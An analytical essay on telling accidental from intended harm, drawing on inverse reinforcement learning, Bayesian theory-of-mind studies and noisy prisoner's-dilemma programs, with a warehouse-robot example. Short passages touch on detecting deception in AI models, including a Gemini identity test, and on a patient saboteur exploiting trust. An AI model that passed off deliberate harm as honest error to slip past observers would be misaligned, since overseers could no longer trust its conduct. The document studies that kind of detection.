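Hong and colleagues tested how an observer's model of human mistakes affects the goal it infers. They used simulated biases and demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer had to infer where the pad was. Its error shrank as the researchers moved its model from near-perfect play towards the way these people actually played, and they found no case in which a small flaw in the model caused a large error.

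This is good evidence about ordinary behaviour, but harm is often rare, and a model of the robot can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about a rare event such as the collision. For example, benign robots with β = 2 and β = 5 both take the detour on at least 98% of trips, but the first is about 400 times as likely to end up in the aisle.

### Carelessness and indifference

An observer can infer only the product of β and the size of the reward from choices, so even unlimited data can fail to determine the noise level. Suppose a careless robot has β = 1 and values the aisle at −2, while a careful robot has β = 4 and values it at −0.5. The product is −2 for both, so both take the aisle on 12% of trips, and an observer who watches only this route can't tell them apart. The observer can predict the next collision without knowing which robot it is, but the difference matters for assigning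 blame, because the careless robot minds breaking the boxes and is bad at avoiding them, while the careful one is good at getting what it wants and hardly minds breaking them.

A known change in the reward would distinguish the careless robot from the careful one. If the operator adds a penalty of 1 for taking the aisle, the careless robot values the aisle at −3 and takes it on 4.7% of trips. The careful robot values it at −1.5 but takes it on only 0.25% of trips, because its β is four times as high. Calibration on known rewards works for the same reason, since it gives the observer a unit for measuring unknown ones.

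Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study the same ambiguity in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. They assume that each player makes Boltzmann choices given how the other plays, so a highly rational player in a low-stakes game behaves exactly like an irrational player in a high-stakes one. Their method estimates both the rewards and the noise in two steps. It first uses the frequencies of the players' moves to estimate the reward parameters multiplied by β. It then assumes that the overall size of the reward parameters is known, and divides by that size to get β. The method gives a unique answer as long as the players do not choose purely at random and their moves reveal every component of the reward.

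In simulated games with ten moves for each player and 10,000 observed rounds, the true β was 0.5 and the reward parameters had a total size of 1. The method, which was given this size but not β, recovered the parameters with an average error of 0.12. A standard method had an error of 0.50 when it assumed β = 1 and 1.04 when it assumed β = 0.25. These errors are close to what halving or doubling a reward of size 1 would produce. With the correct β, the standard method had an error of 0.14, so knowing the size of the reward was about as useful as knowing the noise level.

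The observer still has to know either the size of the reward or the noise level. Virk and colleagues show that if the assumed size is wrong by some factor, the estimate of the noise is wrong by the same factor, though the estimated relative importance of the different parts of the reward is still correct. In the warehouse, an observer with plenty of data could learn that a robot's reward penalizes a broken box twice as much as a late parcel without learning how large either penalty is.

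### What a wrong noise level does when data are plentiful

Even when β is known, behaviour does not fully determine the rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show this for a close relative of the Boltzmann model in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The probabilities of the actions in each state add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves one free number per state, which is the potential described earlier. Watching the actor in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the rewards up to a constant added to all of them.

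Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a second kind of freedom in the reward, which appears when the outcome of an action is uncertain. Suppose half of all trips down the aisle end in a collision. A robot that loses 4 units of reward in each collision then behaves exactly like one that loses 2 whenever it enters the aisle, whether or not it hits anything. The difference does not matter for planning routes in the same warehouse, but an observer who wants to know whether the robot cares about the boxes would have to watch it in a wider aisle, where collisions are less common.

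Skalse and Abate also worked out which errors in the model an observer can tolerate if it knows the actor's whole policy. The Boltzmann observer can be wrong about β, because the error only rescales the inferred reward and doesn't change the ranking of all possible policies. If the observer needs the whole ranking, it can't tolerate any other error. If it only needs to know which policies are best for the actor, it can tolerate many more errors, as long as the actor in each state takes every action some of the time and the best one most often.

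In the table at the start of the section, the choice of β changed the verdict from accident to sabotage, but it doesn't change the verdict when the observer has enough data. If a robot takes the aisle on 12% of a very large number of trips, an observer who assumes β = 1 infers that the aisle is worth −2 to it, one who assumes β = 0.1 infers −20, and one who assumes β = 5 infers −0.4. All three conclude that the robot would rather avoid the boxes, because it avoids them more than half the time. After a single collision, the observer doesn't know how often the robot takes the aisle, so the verdict depends on the assumed noise level.

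The assumed noise level matters most when evidence is scarce, and serious harms often happen only once. Plenty of data helps only if mistakes are in the minority, and they aren't for a robot that follows an old map into the aisle on most trips.

The observer can also easily get the sign of a preference wrong when the actor barely cares. A robot that takes the aisle on 49% of trips seems to dislike it slightly, and one that takes it on 51% seems to like it slightly, so a small error in the estimated frequency can reverse the conclusion. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward has this weakness, although their proof depends on rewards very close to zero.

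Skalse and Abate also find that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. Hong and colleagues prove that for short-sighted actors the expected error is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor, but they assume that the data identify a single reward function. Skalse and Abate's worst cases come from reward functions that differ by a potential, so that they produce the same behaviour under one discount factor but not under another. Which result is the better guide depends on how much the observer already knows about the kinds of reward an actor might have.

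More data do not correct a wrong β. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments in which it watches an expert, which reduced the number of demonstrations it needed by up to a factor of five. Their main guarantees assume that β is known. For an observer with the wrong β, they show that the expert looks exactly like one with a rescaled reward, and that for small mismatches the resulting loss is at most a constant times

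(true β / assumed β − 1)²

The limit is therefore four times as high when the true β is 20% above the assumed one as when it is 10% above. In Villin and colleagues' setting, an agent also gains value by acting randomly, so the best policy depends on the size of the reward as well as the ranking of outcomes. They note that no number of demonstrations removes this loss. In the warehouse, an observer with the wrong β could watch a robot for years, establish beyond doubt that it prefers not to break the boxes, and still misjudge how strong that preference is.

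## Whether false beliefs and ignorance can be told apart from hostile goals

Low noise makes a collision look like sabotage only if the observer assumes that every robot knows about the boxes. A benign robot can plan perfectly, never skid, and still drive into them because its map shows an empty aisle. Suppose a clear aisle is worth +1 to a benign robot because it saves time, and hitting the boxes subtracts 3, which gives the −2 used so far. A benign robot that believes the aisle is clear rates it at +1. The hostile robot also rates the aisle at +1, but only because it wants the boxes broken.

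The Boltzmann formula uses the value the robot itself assigns to the aisle, so hostile and mistaken robots take the aisle equally often at every β. Suppose the observer initially believes that 5% of robots are hostile, 5% are mistaken, and 90% are benign and well informed. At β = 5, one collision practically rules out the informed robots and leaves about a 50% probability each for hostile and mistaken. When the observer considered only hostile and informed robots, the same collision at the same β made hostility 99.9% probable. When noise is low, then, the observer must conclude that the harm was intended only if it has left false beliefs out of its hypotheses.

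At β = 1, after one collision, the probability is 20% that the robot is hostile, 20% that it is mistaken and 59% that it is informed but made a random error. If the robot keeps colliding and nothing corrects its map, the probabilities that it is hostile and that it is mistaken each rise to 40% after two collisions and 48% after three. Neither can pass 50%, because the odds between them never change, as in the earlier example of a common map fault. If old maps were four times as common as hostile robots, the probability of hostility could never exceed 20%. An operator can check how common old maps are by comparing its robots' maps with the shelves.

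The same harmful behavior can fit either a false belief or a hostile goal. This is a special case of the ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since a planner can include false beliefs. It is easier to resolve than the general case because the observer can test a particular belief.

### Doubt is a weaker excuse than error

If an ignorant robot gives the boxes a probability of q, the aisle is worth

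(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−2) = 1 − 3q

If a benign robot believes there are even odds that the aisle is clear, taking it has an expected value of −0.5, and at β = 1 the robot takes it with probability 0.38. A hostile robot is about 1.9 times as likely to take the aisle at β = 1, and 13 times as likely at β = 5. Ignorance is therefore a weaker excuse than a false belief, because a benign robot in doubt has a reason to stay out. Looking first and taking the aisle only when it is clear is worth 0.5 on average, compared with 0 for always taking the detour.

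An actor's choices may still not show how likely it thought the harm was. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, explains the reason, which economists have long known. Expected value multiplies the probability of each state by the value of the outcome in that state, so doubling the probability and halving the value leaves the product and every choice the same.

For example, suppose two robots are deciding whether to drive down an aisle that boxes might be blocking. The first thinks there is a 10% chance of boxes, and would lose 10 by hitting them and gain 1 if the aisle is clear. The second thinks there is a 50% chance, and would lose 2 or gain 1.8. Driving down the aisle has an expected value of −0.1 for both, and they would agree on every other bet about whether it is clear, even though the first robot thinks a collision is much less likely and minds it much more.

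Economists usually deal with this by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Tsakas shows how much depends on that assumption with the example of a woman whose husband may or may not recover from paralysis. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. If money is worth three times as much to her when he is well enough to enjoy it with her, she must think he has a 75% chance.

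His solution is to have the wife bet on a different question, which is whether her husband received a new drug or a placebo in a trial that assigns each with equal probability. Once the husband's health is settled, she has no reason to care which he received, so her bets reveal only her beliefs. If she puts the chance that he received the drug at 60% if he recovers and 20% if he doesn't, she must think he has a 75% chance of recovery overall and a 60% chance without the drug. This method requires people to accept bets and answer honestly, which someone under suspicion may not do.

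### What the robot has seen

A collision usually shows a robot that its map was wrong. Once a benign robot has seen the boxes, it values the aisle at −2 again, and its behaviour should diverge from a saboteur's. The observer can also tell the two apart by moving the boxes to the detour without telling the robots. A robot with an old map will still prefer the aisle, while a hostile robot that knows where the boxes are will take the detour.

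| What the observer sees (β = 1) | Chance if hostile | Chance if mistaken | Odds of hostility over mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A collision before the robot has seen the boxes | 73% | 73% | Unchanged |
| A collision after it has seen them | 73% | 12% | Multiplied by 6.1 |
| A detour after it has seen them | 27% | 88% | Divided by 3.3 |
| The detour, after someone moves the boxes there | 73% | 27% | Multiplied by 2.7 |
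| The aisle, after someone moves the boxes to the detour | 27% | 73% | Divided by 2.7 |

If the probability of hostility is 20% after the first collision, a second collision after the robot has seen the boxes raises it to 61%, and a detour lowers it to 7%. At β = 5, where noise is low, a second collision makes hostility practically certain, and a detour lowers its probability from 50% to 0.7%. Low noise therefore helps a lot in separating the two explanations once the robot has seen the boxes, although it didn't help before.

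All of this assumes that the robot registered what was in front of it. If the observer is only 50% sure of that, a second collision at β = 1 multiplies the odds by 1.7 instead of 6.1. This doubt limits the factor even when the robot plans carefully. At β = 5, the factor would be about 22,000 if the robot had certainly registered the boxes, but a 10% chance that its camera missed them reduces it to 10. The observer could therefore learn more from a record of what the camera detected than from several further collisions.

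The observation also has to correct the belief that caused the harm. A robot that thinks the boxes are rubbish awaiting the crusher will drive into them even after seeing them clearly, and the observer will wrongly treat this as evidence of a hostile goal.

Sometimes the robot's behaviour before the collision shows what it knew. If it turned its parcel away from the boxes before reaching them, it can hardly have thought the aisle was empty. Similarly, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) say in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what the actor claims to believe.

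### How people infer beliefs and desires together

People seem to keep track of what an actor could see. In the 2017 study that used the food trucks, Baker and colleagues put perception into the observer's model as a separate step:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

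The observer starts with a prior over what the actor wants, what it believes and how things really are. The actor sees whatever is in its line of sight, updates its old belief by Bayes' rule, and then makes a Boltzmann choice based on the new belief. The program evaluates a grid of possible beliefs and desires, and gives more weight to combinations that make the observed path likely.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched 73 short animations of a student looking for lunch. They rated how much he liked each of three trucks and what he had thought, before he set out, was in the parking spot behind the building. The model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. Baker and colleagues also tested a version in which the student always knows where the trucks are. Its predictions correlated at 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs, so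 leaving out false beliefs also made the model worse at matching people's judgments of what the student wanted.

Adjusting the noise parameter, β, did not make up for leaving out false beliefs. In the first experiment, the best-fitting β was 2.5 for the full model and 9 for the version without false beliefs. In the second, it was 1.5 for the full model and 0.25 for the version without false beliefs.

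That experiment hid the food carts from the participants. The 176 people included in the analysis knew which carts the actor preferred, saw the path it took, and had to work out where each cart stood. The full model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91, against 0.63 for the version without false beliefs. A simple rule based on the direction of movement had done almost as well as the full model on beliefs in the first experiment (0.77), but its correlation here was only 0.61.

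The student's path was most informative when he went to look behind the building and then either stayed or turned back. If he walked straight to the nearest truck, neither people nor the model could infer much about his tastes or beliefs. The warehouse robot's detour after a collision is informative because, like the student's turning back, it shows how the actor responds to new information.

Joint inference can also reveal an intention to harm when no harm occurred. People could tell that the student wanted food from a truck that wasn't there. Similarly, if a robot speeds down an aisle that someone has cleared of boxes, an observer who knows that the robot's map still shows the boxes can infer malice.

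These experiments show that people's judgements follow the logic of the model, but not that the judgements are right. The animations displayed the actor's field of view, so participants did not have to infer what it had seen, and no character in them had a hostile goal.

Later systems often take part of the answer as given. *MMToM-QA* (2024) is a set of test questions for machines about a person's belief given their goal, or their goal given their belief. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) starts from a formula much like the one above but assumes that the actor knows the true state of its environment. This assumption makes the calculation easier but rules out ignorance or false belief as an innocent explanation of the collision.

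### Learning an actor's beliefs from other tasks

A false belief should cause errors besides the harmful one. If a robot's map is a month old, the robot will also drive to where shelves used to be and steer around obstacles that are gone. Most of these errors do no harm, which makes them hard to explain as sabotage.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into a method for learning what someone believes about how their actions affect the world. Like one of Shah and colleagues' methods, it first learns from tasks with known rewards, then infers the unknown rewards. But instead of learning a whole planner, it assumes Boltzmann choices, computes the Q-values from the person's beliefs about what each action does, and searches for the beliefs that make the observed actions most probable.

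Watching a person do a single task is not enough to identify their beliefs. If the program has only seen someone walk towards one target, any step fits the belief that every step leads straight there. With several targets, one set of beliefs has to explain all the paths. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the possible beliefs to ones fairly close to reality, which helped when the person's beliefs were in fact close.

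In a simulated grid world, the two-step method recovered accurate rewards from actors with badly wrong beliefs, while standard inverse reinforcement learning did not. Learning beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. Reddy and colleagues connect this failure with Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

They also studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander. The players crashed often, and the program found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. For each action, it then worked out where the craft would have gone in the slower game and chose the action that would take it there in the real one. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the craft carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

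The improvement suggests that the program had learned something real about the players' intentions, but it doesn't prove that they held a false belief. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but reacted too slowly might play much the same way. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that people know the true physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less thought. An observer judging harm would then place the fault in the actor's planning rather than its beliefs, though either explanation would count against hostility.

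An actor with correct beliefs about familiar surroundings can still be hard to predict in new ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* considers a medical AI that knows exactly how two treatments affect its usual patients. Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has seen and done. If some patients start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure, the models favour different treatments. Watching the AI in more environments narrows the possibilities.

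The same paper argues that an observer can use an agent's behaviour to narrow down its beliefs about the harm it does, but only to a range. Suppose a robot knows that the boxes survive 90% of trips by the detour and 40% of trips by the aisle. It could consistently believe any figure from 50% to 60% for the share of aisle trips that break boxes the detour would have spared. That range is narrow enough to be useful, but it depends on the robot having accurate figures, which a robot with an old map doesn't have.

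### Correcting the belief and watching what changes

Telling the actor the truth is a more direct test. Economists who study discrimination have used it on real people, because a manager who dislikes a group may treat its members the same way as a manager who wrongly thinks they work badly. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (2020), Bohren, Haggag and colleagues reviewed 105 papers that tested for discrimination and found that only about 7% examined whether the decision-makers' beliefs were accurate. The usual method compares decisions with the groups' true performance and attributes any unexplained gap to preference, so it classifies discrimination caused by false beliefs as dislike.

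Bohren and colleagues then ran a hiring experiment. Participants acting as employers saw profiles of 20 workers who had answered a set of questions, and stated the most they would pay to hire each one. They were willing to pay less for Americans than for Indians, although the two groups had performed equally well. When asked what they expected, the employers predicted that Americans would do much worse. This mistake explained most of the gap, and any preference that remained seemed to go against the Indian workers. Under the usual assumption that employers' beliefs are accurate, the gap would have looked like prejudice against Americans.

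Finally, the employers learned how each group had really performed and made offers to ten more workers. Their offers moved significantly in the direction the correction implied. As in the warehouse after the robot has seen the boxes, the correction gives an employer a reason to change if the earlier offers came from a false belief, but not if they came from dislike of the group.

*Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) gives a theoretical basis for such tests. An observer who sees how often an actor makes each choice, first with some information and then with strictly more, can identify both what the actor believes and how much it values outcomes in each state. This requires that the actor updates by Bayes' rule and that the information changes its beliefs but not its tastes, according to *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), a UC Irvine talk announcement. Tsakas adds that the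 method may need a lot of data. It therefore suits repeated decisions, such as a bank's decisions on loans, better than a single accident.

### Choosing between outcomes

An observer can also show someone what happened and ask whether they like it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study people who compare short clips of a robot's behaviour, a common way of teaching machines what people want. A clip ends before the story does, so the viewer's choice depends partly on what they expect to happen next. The proposed model gives each clip the score

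score = total reward during the clip + V(state in which the clip ends)

where V is the reward the viewer expects afterwards. V can be completely wrong. The probability of choosing a clip rises with its score, as in the Boltzmann model.

For example, a viewer may want a robot to reach treasure on its right, but wrongly believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. The viewer may therefore prefer a clip in which the robot goes left. A learner that assumes the viewer knows the grid will conclude that the left edge is valuable in itself. With the new score, the learner can attribute the choice to a high V at the left edge and still find that only the treasure is rewarding.

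V cancels out when a robot chooses between two clips that end in the same state. Suppose both end with the parcel delivered and the boxes neatly stacked, but in one the robot took the detour, and in the other it knocked the boxes over and a worker restacked them. At β = 1, a benign robot would pick the collision 12% of the time, whatever map it has, and a hostile one would pick it 73% of the time. Seeing the robot pick the collision clip once is as informative as seeing a second real collision, and it causes no damage.

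Marklund and Van Roy prove that this method recovers the right rewards under two assumptions. The first is that the viewer's preferences about the endless future fit some reward function over what happens at each step. The second is that the viewer judges every clip by imagining the same kind of continuation, in which the clip has no lasting effect on how often each state occurs. The second assumption may not hold for serious harms, since some of them permanently change what happens afterward.

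In one test of the method, two simulated people both wanted a robot to reach the corner of a 5-by-5 grid, but one believed it could pass through the walls. After about 15,000 comparisons of very short clips, the learner had recovered the same goal from both people, and its reward estimates were typically off by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when expectations about the future had more weight, and faster when the clips being compared ended in the same state.

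The separation fails if people instead compare each move with the move they wrongly think best. In that case, none of the three scoring methods that Marklund and Van Roy consider recovers the right goal. They also explain why learning from clips may require weaker assumptions than learning from actions. A clip includes the outcome, so the viewer can judge whether it meets their goal, while an action shows only what the actor expected. But the method works only if the viewer wants to be understood, since a saboteur would pick the detour.

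### Mistakes that never get corrected

Some false beliefs last because nothing contradicts them. Bohren and colleagues describe learning traps, in which people get little or no feedback on their decisions. For instance, an employer who never hires from a group won't find out how well its members work. Similarly, a robot with no working sensor in its bumper can't learn that it has hit something, so its hundredth collision gives an observer no more evidence about its goals than its first. The observer needs to repair the sensor before another collision can count as evidence.

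It is also ambiguous when an actor doesn't change after being corrected. Bohren and colleagues suggest that a mistaken belief may come from dislike, and that someone who holds such a belief is unlikely to change when told the truth. But an honest person might not change either, because they don't trust the source or because they interpret the new facts through a wrong theory of how things work. A change of behaviour is fairly good evidence of an honest mistake, at least if the actor didn't know anyone was testing them.

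The actor's own statements may not help. The system in *AutoToM* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how likely a statement is, given the speaker's belief and goal. The model is instructed that someone who wants to hinder others is likely to say something they don't believe. A saboteur is then about as likely as a robot with an old map to say "I thought the aisle was empty," so the statement leaves the odds between sabotage and a false belief unchanged.

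A language model's beliefs may change from one test to the next. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini, in its standing instructions, that it was a different model called Qwen. Gemini kept to this under ordinary questioning, and they think the instruction changed what it believed about itself. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen had a different effect. If they are right, a false statement about its identity would be an honest error when Gemini had been told it was Qwen, and an observer who had established its belief in another conversation would wrongly call the statement a lie. They note that we can usually infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we have a good idea of what it wants, whereas a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain.

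An actor can also have a reason to stay mistaken. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 10% chance of boxes in the aisle. Going in without looking is worth 0.7 to a benign robot, and glancing first would add 0.2 on average by preventing collisions. If the glance itself subtracts 0.01 and the robot never looks, it probably minds hitting boxes much less than a benign robot would. Its belief that the aisle is usually clear may be sincere, and a collision may still surprise it. The evidence about its goals is its earlier decision not to look, which an observer who starts watching at the entrance to the aisle will miss.

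## Whether repeated encounters reveal which harms were accidents

Repeated encounters help an observer distinguish independent slips from a harmful policy, because the policy is likely to persist. A robot that is trying to break the boxes on Monday will probably still be trying on Tuesday, but a wheel that skids on Monday is no more likely than usual to skid on Tuesday. At β = 1, if the observer considers only hostile and well-informed benign robots, each collision multiplies the odds of hostility by 6.1 and each detour divides them by 3.3. One collision followed by two detours therefore lowers the probability of hostility from 5% to 2.9%.

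The table shows the effect of an unbroken run of collisions, first without robots that have an old map and then with them. It uses the earlier priors of 5% hostile, 5% mistaken and 90% informed, and assumes that nothing corrects the mistaken robot's map.

| Collisions in a row | Hostile, if old maps are left out | Hostile | Mistaken | Informed, but made random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
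| 1 | 24% | 20% | 20% | 59% |
| 2 | 66% | 40% | 40% | 19% |
| 3 | 92% | 48% | 48% | 4% |

Three collisions almost rule out random error, but they do nothing to separate the hostile robot from the mistaken one.

The slips must also be independent. If a leaking pipe keeps the floor wet at the entrance to the aisle, a benign robot may skid there every day, and its skids will look like a policy. The observer could check whether other robots skid at the same spot.

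How the observer learned of the run of collisions also matters. A benign robot with β = 1 has about a one in four chance of hitting the boxes three times in a row at some point in 200 trips. An observer who counts every trip will not be misled by such a run, because the detours are evidence that the robot is benign. A manager who reads only the accident reports may be, because the reports leave out the detours.

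### Waiting to see whether a deviation persists

Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, built a program on the principle that slips don't persist. They begin with a story from the First World War. A salvo landed during a quiet spell between British and German infantry, and a German soldier climbed up and shouted an apology, blaming the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau think the British believed him because his apology fitted how the German infantry had behaved until then.

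Their program plays the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly and simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In the noisy version, each move has a small chance of turning into its opposite, and neither player can tell whether the other's move was intended.

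The program first learns rules for how its partner responds to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. If the partner has responded to an outcome in the same way several times in a row, the program adopts a firm rule, such as "after we both cooperate, the partner cooperates". Until it has learned such rules, it assumes that the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move.

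When the partner breaks a firm rule, the program counts the breach but keeps the rule and goes on playing as if the partner's policy were the same. If the partner follows the rule the next time the situation arises, the program treats the deviation as noise and resets the count to zero. If the count exceeds a threshold, the program treats the breaches as a change of policy and starts learning the partner's rules afresh. The threshold was 4 in the best version, so relearning began only after five breaches with no return to the rule between them. If each move has a 10% chance of going wrong by accident, the chance that five given moves all do is 1 in 100,000.

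A simpler program might keep a running average of how often the partner cooperates, on the assumption that slips will average out. Au and Nau explain that this can fail because slips sometimes cluster. In a game of 200 rounds with 10% noise, there is an 84% chance that slips will affect two consecutive rounds at some point, and a 16% chance that they will affect three. Such a cluster can shift the average enough to change the program's next move, which may then provoke the partner.

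In 2005, Au and Nau entered nine versions of their program in a tournament of 165 programs with 10% noise. The best came third, with an average of 408 points a game, and seven of the nine finished in the top ten. The two programs that finished above them each had help from 19 others by the same entrant, which were designed to lower their own scores to raise that program's score. Tit-for-tat came 33rd, with 388 points.

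Points are only indirect evidence that the program diagnosed slips correctly, since being patient with everyone might have earned them too. But a more patient version of tit-for-tat, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, came 30th. Against programs that weren't part of a team, it reached mutual cooperation about as often as Au and Nau's best program (55% of rounds compared with 54%). It also cooperated with a defecting partner more often (20% of rounds compared with 15%), so Au and Nau's program seems to have done better by choosing when to be patient. A longer account, *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006), describes another of their entries, which learned its partner's behaviour but didn't detect noise. It came around 30th in three of the five runs and around 70th in the other two. It also returned to cooperation in a different way, so the lack of noise detection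 may not explain the whole gap.

Waiting did little harm in this tournament, because tolerating a few deliberate defections loses only a few points, while retaliating against a slip can end cooperation for the rest of the game. Waiting is harder to justify if each breach destroys a crate of glassware. When a serious harm happens only once, the observer has no later encounters to learn from, unless the actor is a program that someone can run again from the same starting point.

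### Partners who are hard to predict

Noise detection of this kind needs a partner who mostly behaves predictably. If a robot chooses its route at random, the observer can't learn a firm rule that the robot might later break. Au and Nau argue that this is a minor limitation in the prisoner's dilemma, because players do well by being easy to understand and many well-known strategies follow fixed rules.

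They acknowledge a more serious problem. A "hypocrite" could play tit-for-tat most of the time and occasionally defect on purpose, and the program cannot distinguish these defections from noise. Suppose slips reverse 10% of moves, and a hypocrite who would otherwise cooperate intends to defect in 10% of rounds. It will actually defect in 18% of rounds, or about 36 times in 200, compared with about 20 times for an honest partner. An observer who knows the slip rate can therefore detect the hypocrite's policy by counting defections, but can't tell which of the 36 were deliberate and which were slips, though about half were slips. If the observer doesn't know the slip rate, counting can't expose the hypocrite either, because an honest partner with a slip rate of 18% would defect just as often.

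Au and Nau suggested that a statistical test would work better than their count of breaches. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) develops such tests for players who have agreed to choose their actions at random with certain probabilities. Each player sees what the others do but not the probabilities they use, so a single action can't prove a breach. The players cooperate until a test rejects the hypothesis that everyone is keeping to the agreement, and then punish permanently.

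One of their tests can run after every round. It uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that has no tendency to grow if the partner is innocent. The warehouse odds provide a simple example. Start at 1, multiply by 6.133 for each collision, and multiply by 0.3053 for each detour (the same as dividing by 3.3). A benign robot at β = 1 collides on 11.92% of trips, so its average multiplier is

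0.1192 × 6.133 + 0.8808 × 0.3053 = 1.000

By Ville's inequality, the measure for a benign robot has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the observer watches. Three collisions on the first three trips bring the measure to about 230, enough for an accusation at the threshold of 100. If a single detour comes first, the same three collisions bring it only to 70. This addresses the problem of picking a run of collisions out of a long record, because the earlier detours have already lowered the measure.

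Capitaine and colleagues also prove a limit on the average time the test takes to detect a deviation, but only for partners who deviate in the same way every round. For partners who vary their behaviour, they propose testing separate blocks of rounds, which loses the overall limit on false accusations. For example, if each block had a 1% chance of a false alarm, an innocent partner would have a 63% chance of being falsely accused at least once in 100 blocks.

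Anti-doping authorities already use repeated testing of this general kind to check whether an athlete's measurements over time are consistent with natural variation. A failed test shows that someone's behaviour has departed from what the observer expected of an innocent actor, but it doesn't show why, since a robot with an outdated map would fail as surely as a saboteur.

### When the other side has a reason to retaliate

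In the warehouse example, the robot's policy does not depend on what the observer does. When two agents deal with each other repeatedly, each one's reaction becomes part of the other's reason for acting. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, study this in the noisy prisoner's dilemma, using agents that treat the partner's intention as hidden and the executed move as a noisy sign of it. They derive how many defections in a window of h rounds such an agent should put down to noise:

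k* = ½ × [h + log(pʰ / (1 − pʰ)) / log((1 − ε) / ε)], rounded down

Here ε is the chance that a move flips, and p is the agent's estimate of the chance that a cooperative partner will still intend to cooperate in the next round. The formula compares a partner who meant to cooperate throughout the window with one who meant to defect throughout. If the two are equally likely beforehand, the fraction with the logarithms is zero and the agent excuses defections in up to about half the rounds. A higher p makes the agent more lenient. At 5% noise, the simulated agents had learned a p of 0.954 after 500 rounds. With that p, an agent following the formula excuses up to two defections in five rounds.

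When two of these agents played each other, they cooperated in about 80% of rounds at 5% noise, 60% at 10% and only 25% at 15%. Cooperation fell because the agents' intentions changed, not because slips became harder to recognise. Even at 15% noise, excusing up to two defections in a five-round window would correctly classify 97% of windows in which the partner meant to cooperate throughout, and 97% of those in which it meant to defect throughout. But a slip sometimes provoked deliberate retaliation, which the other agent correctly recognised as deliberate and answered with its own. A series of accidents could therefore reduce cooperation even when each agent judged the other's intentions correctly.

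Against tit-for-tat, whose rule never changes, there was no such collapse, and the intention-inferring agents did better than agents that took every move at face value. At 25% noise, though, the two kinds scored about the same. Mahadew and Shock gave only the intention-inferring agents the true noise level, so part of their advantage came from this extra information.

An intended defection can still be self-defence, so knowing that someone acted deliberately is not enough to establish a hostile goal. In 2025, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, presented an agent that takes this into account. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator, and its utility is

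own payoff + Σ over other players of [their payoff × belief that they are also Bayesian Reciprocators]

The reciprocator cares about others to the extent that it thinks they are the same kind of agent as itself. A selfish player counts only its own payoff, and an altruistic player counts everyone's equally. The reciprocator uses Bayes' rule to infer which kind of player it is dealing with. Its likelihood function allows for errors by assigning probability 1 − ε to the action that would maximise the other player's utility and ε/n to each other action, where n is the number of actions available.

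That likelihood depends on what the other player believes. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player can pay 1 to give the other 3, or keep the money. Suppose ε = 0.1, and Bob initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice is a reciprocator, a 25% chance that she is selfish and a 25% chance that she is altruistic. If Alice is a reciprocator with the same initial beliefs about Bob, giving is worth −1 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5 to her, so she should give. If she keeps the money, Bob's probability that she is selfish rises to 86%, and the remaining 14% is the chance that she meant to give and slipped.

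Now suppose Bob had kept the money first. A reciprocating Alice would think that Bob was probably selfish, with only about a 10% chance of being a reciprocator. Giving would then be worth about −0.7 to her, so she would keep the money too. If Bob took this into account when she kept the money, he would think she had a 65% chance of being a reciprocator and a 33% chance of being selfish. If he forgot that Alice had seen him keep the money, he would again put the probability that she was selfish at 86%, and might punish her for a response he had provoked.

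Earlier trust also changes how Bob treats a slip. If he is already 95% sure that Alice is a reciprocator and she then keeps the money unprovoked, his confidence falls only to 67%, and he still has reason to give. At the start of the relationship, the same action would have lowered it from 50% to about 10%. Bob therefore forgives late errors more readily than early ones, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare to the importance people attach to first impressions. A patient saboteur could exploit this by behaving well until the stakes were high.

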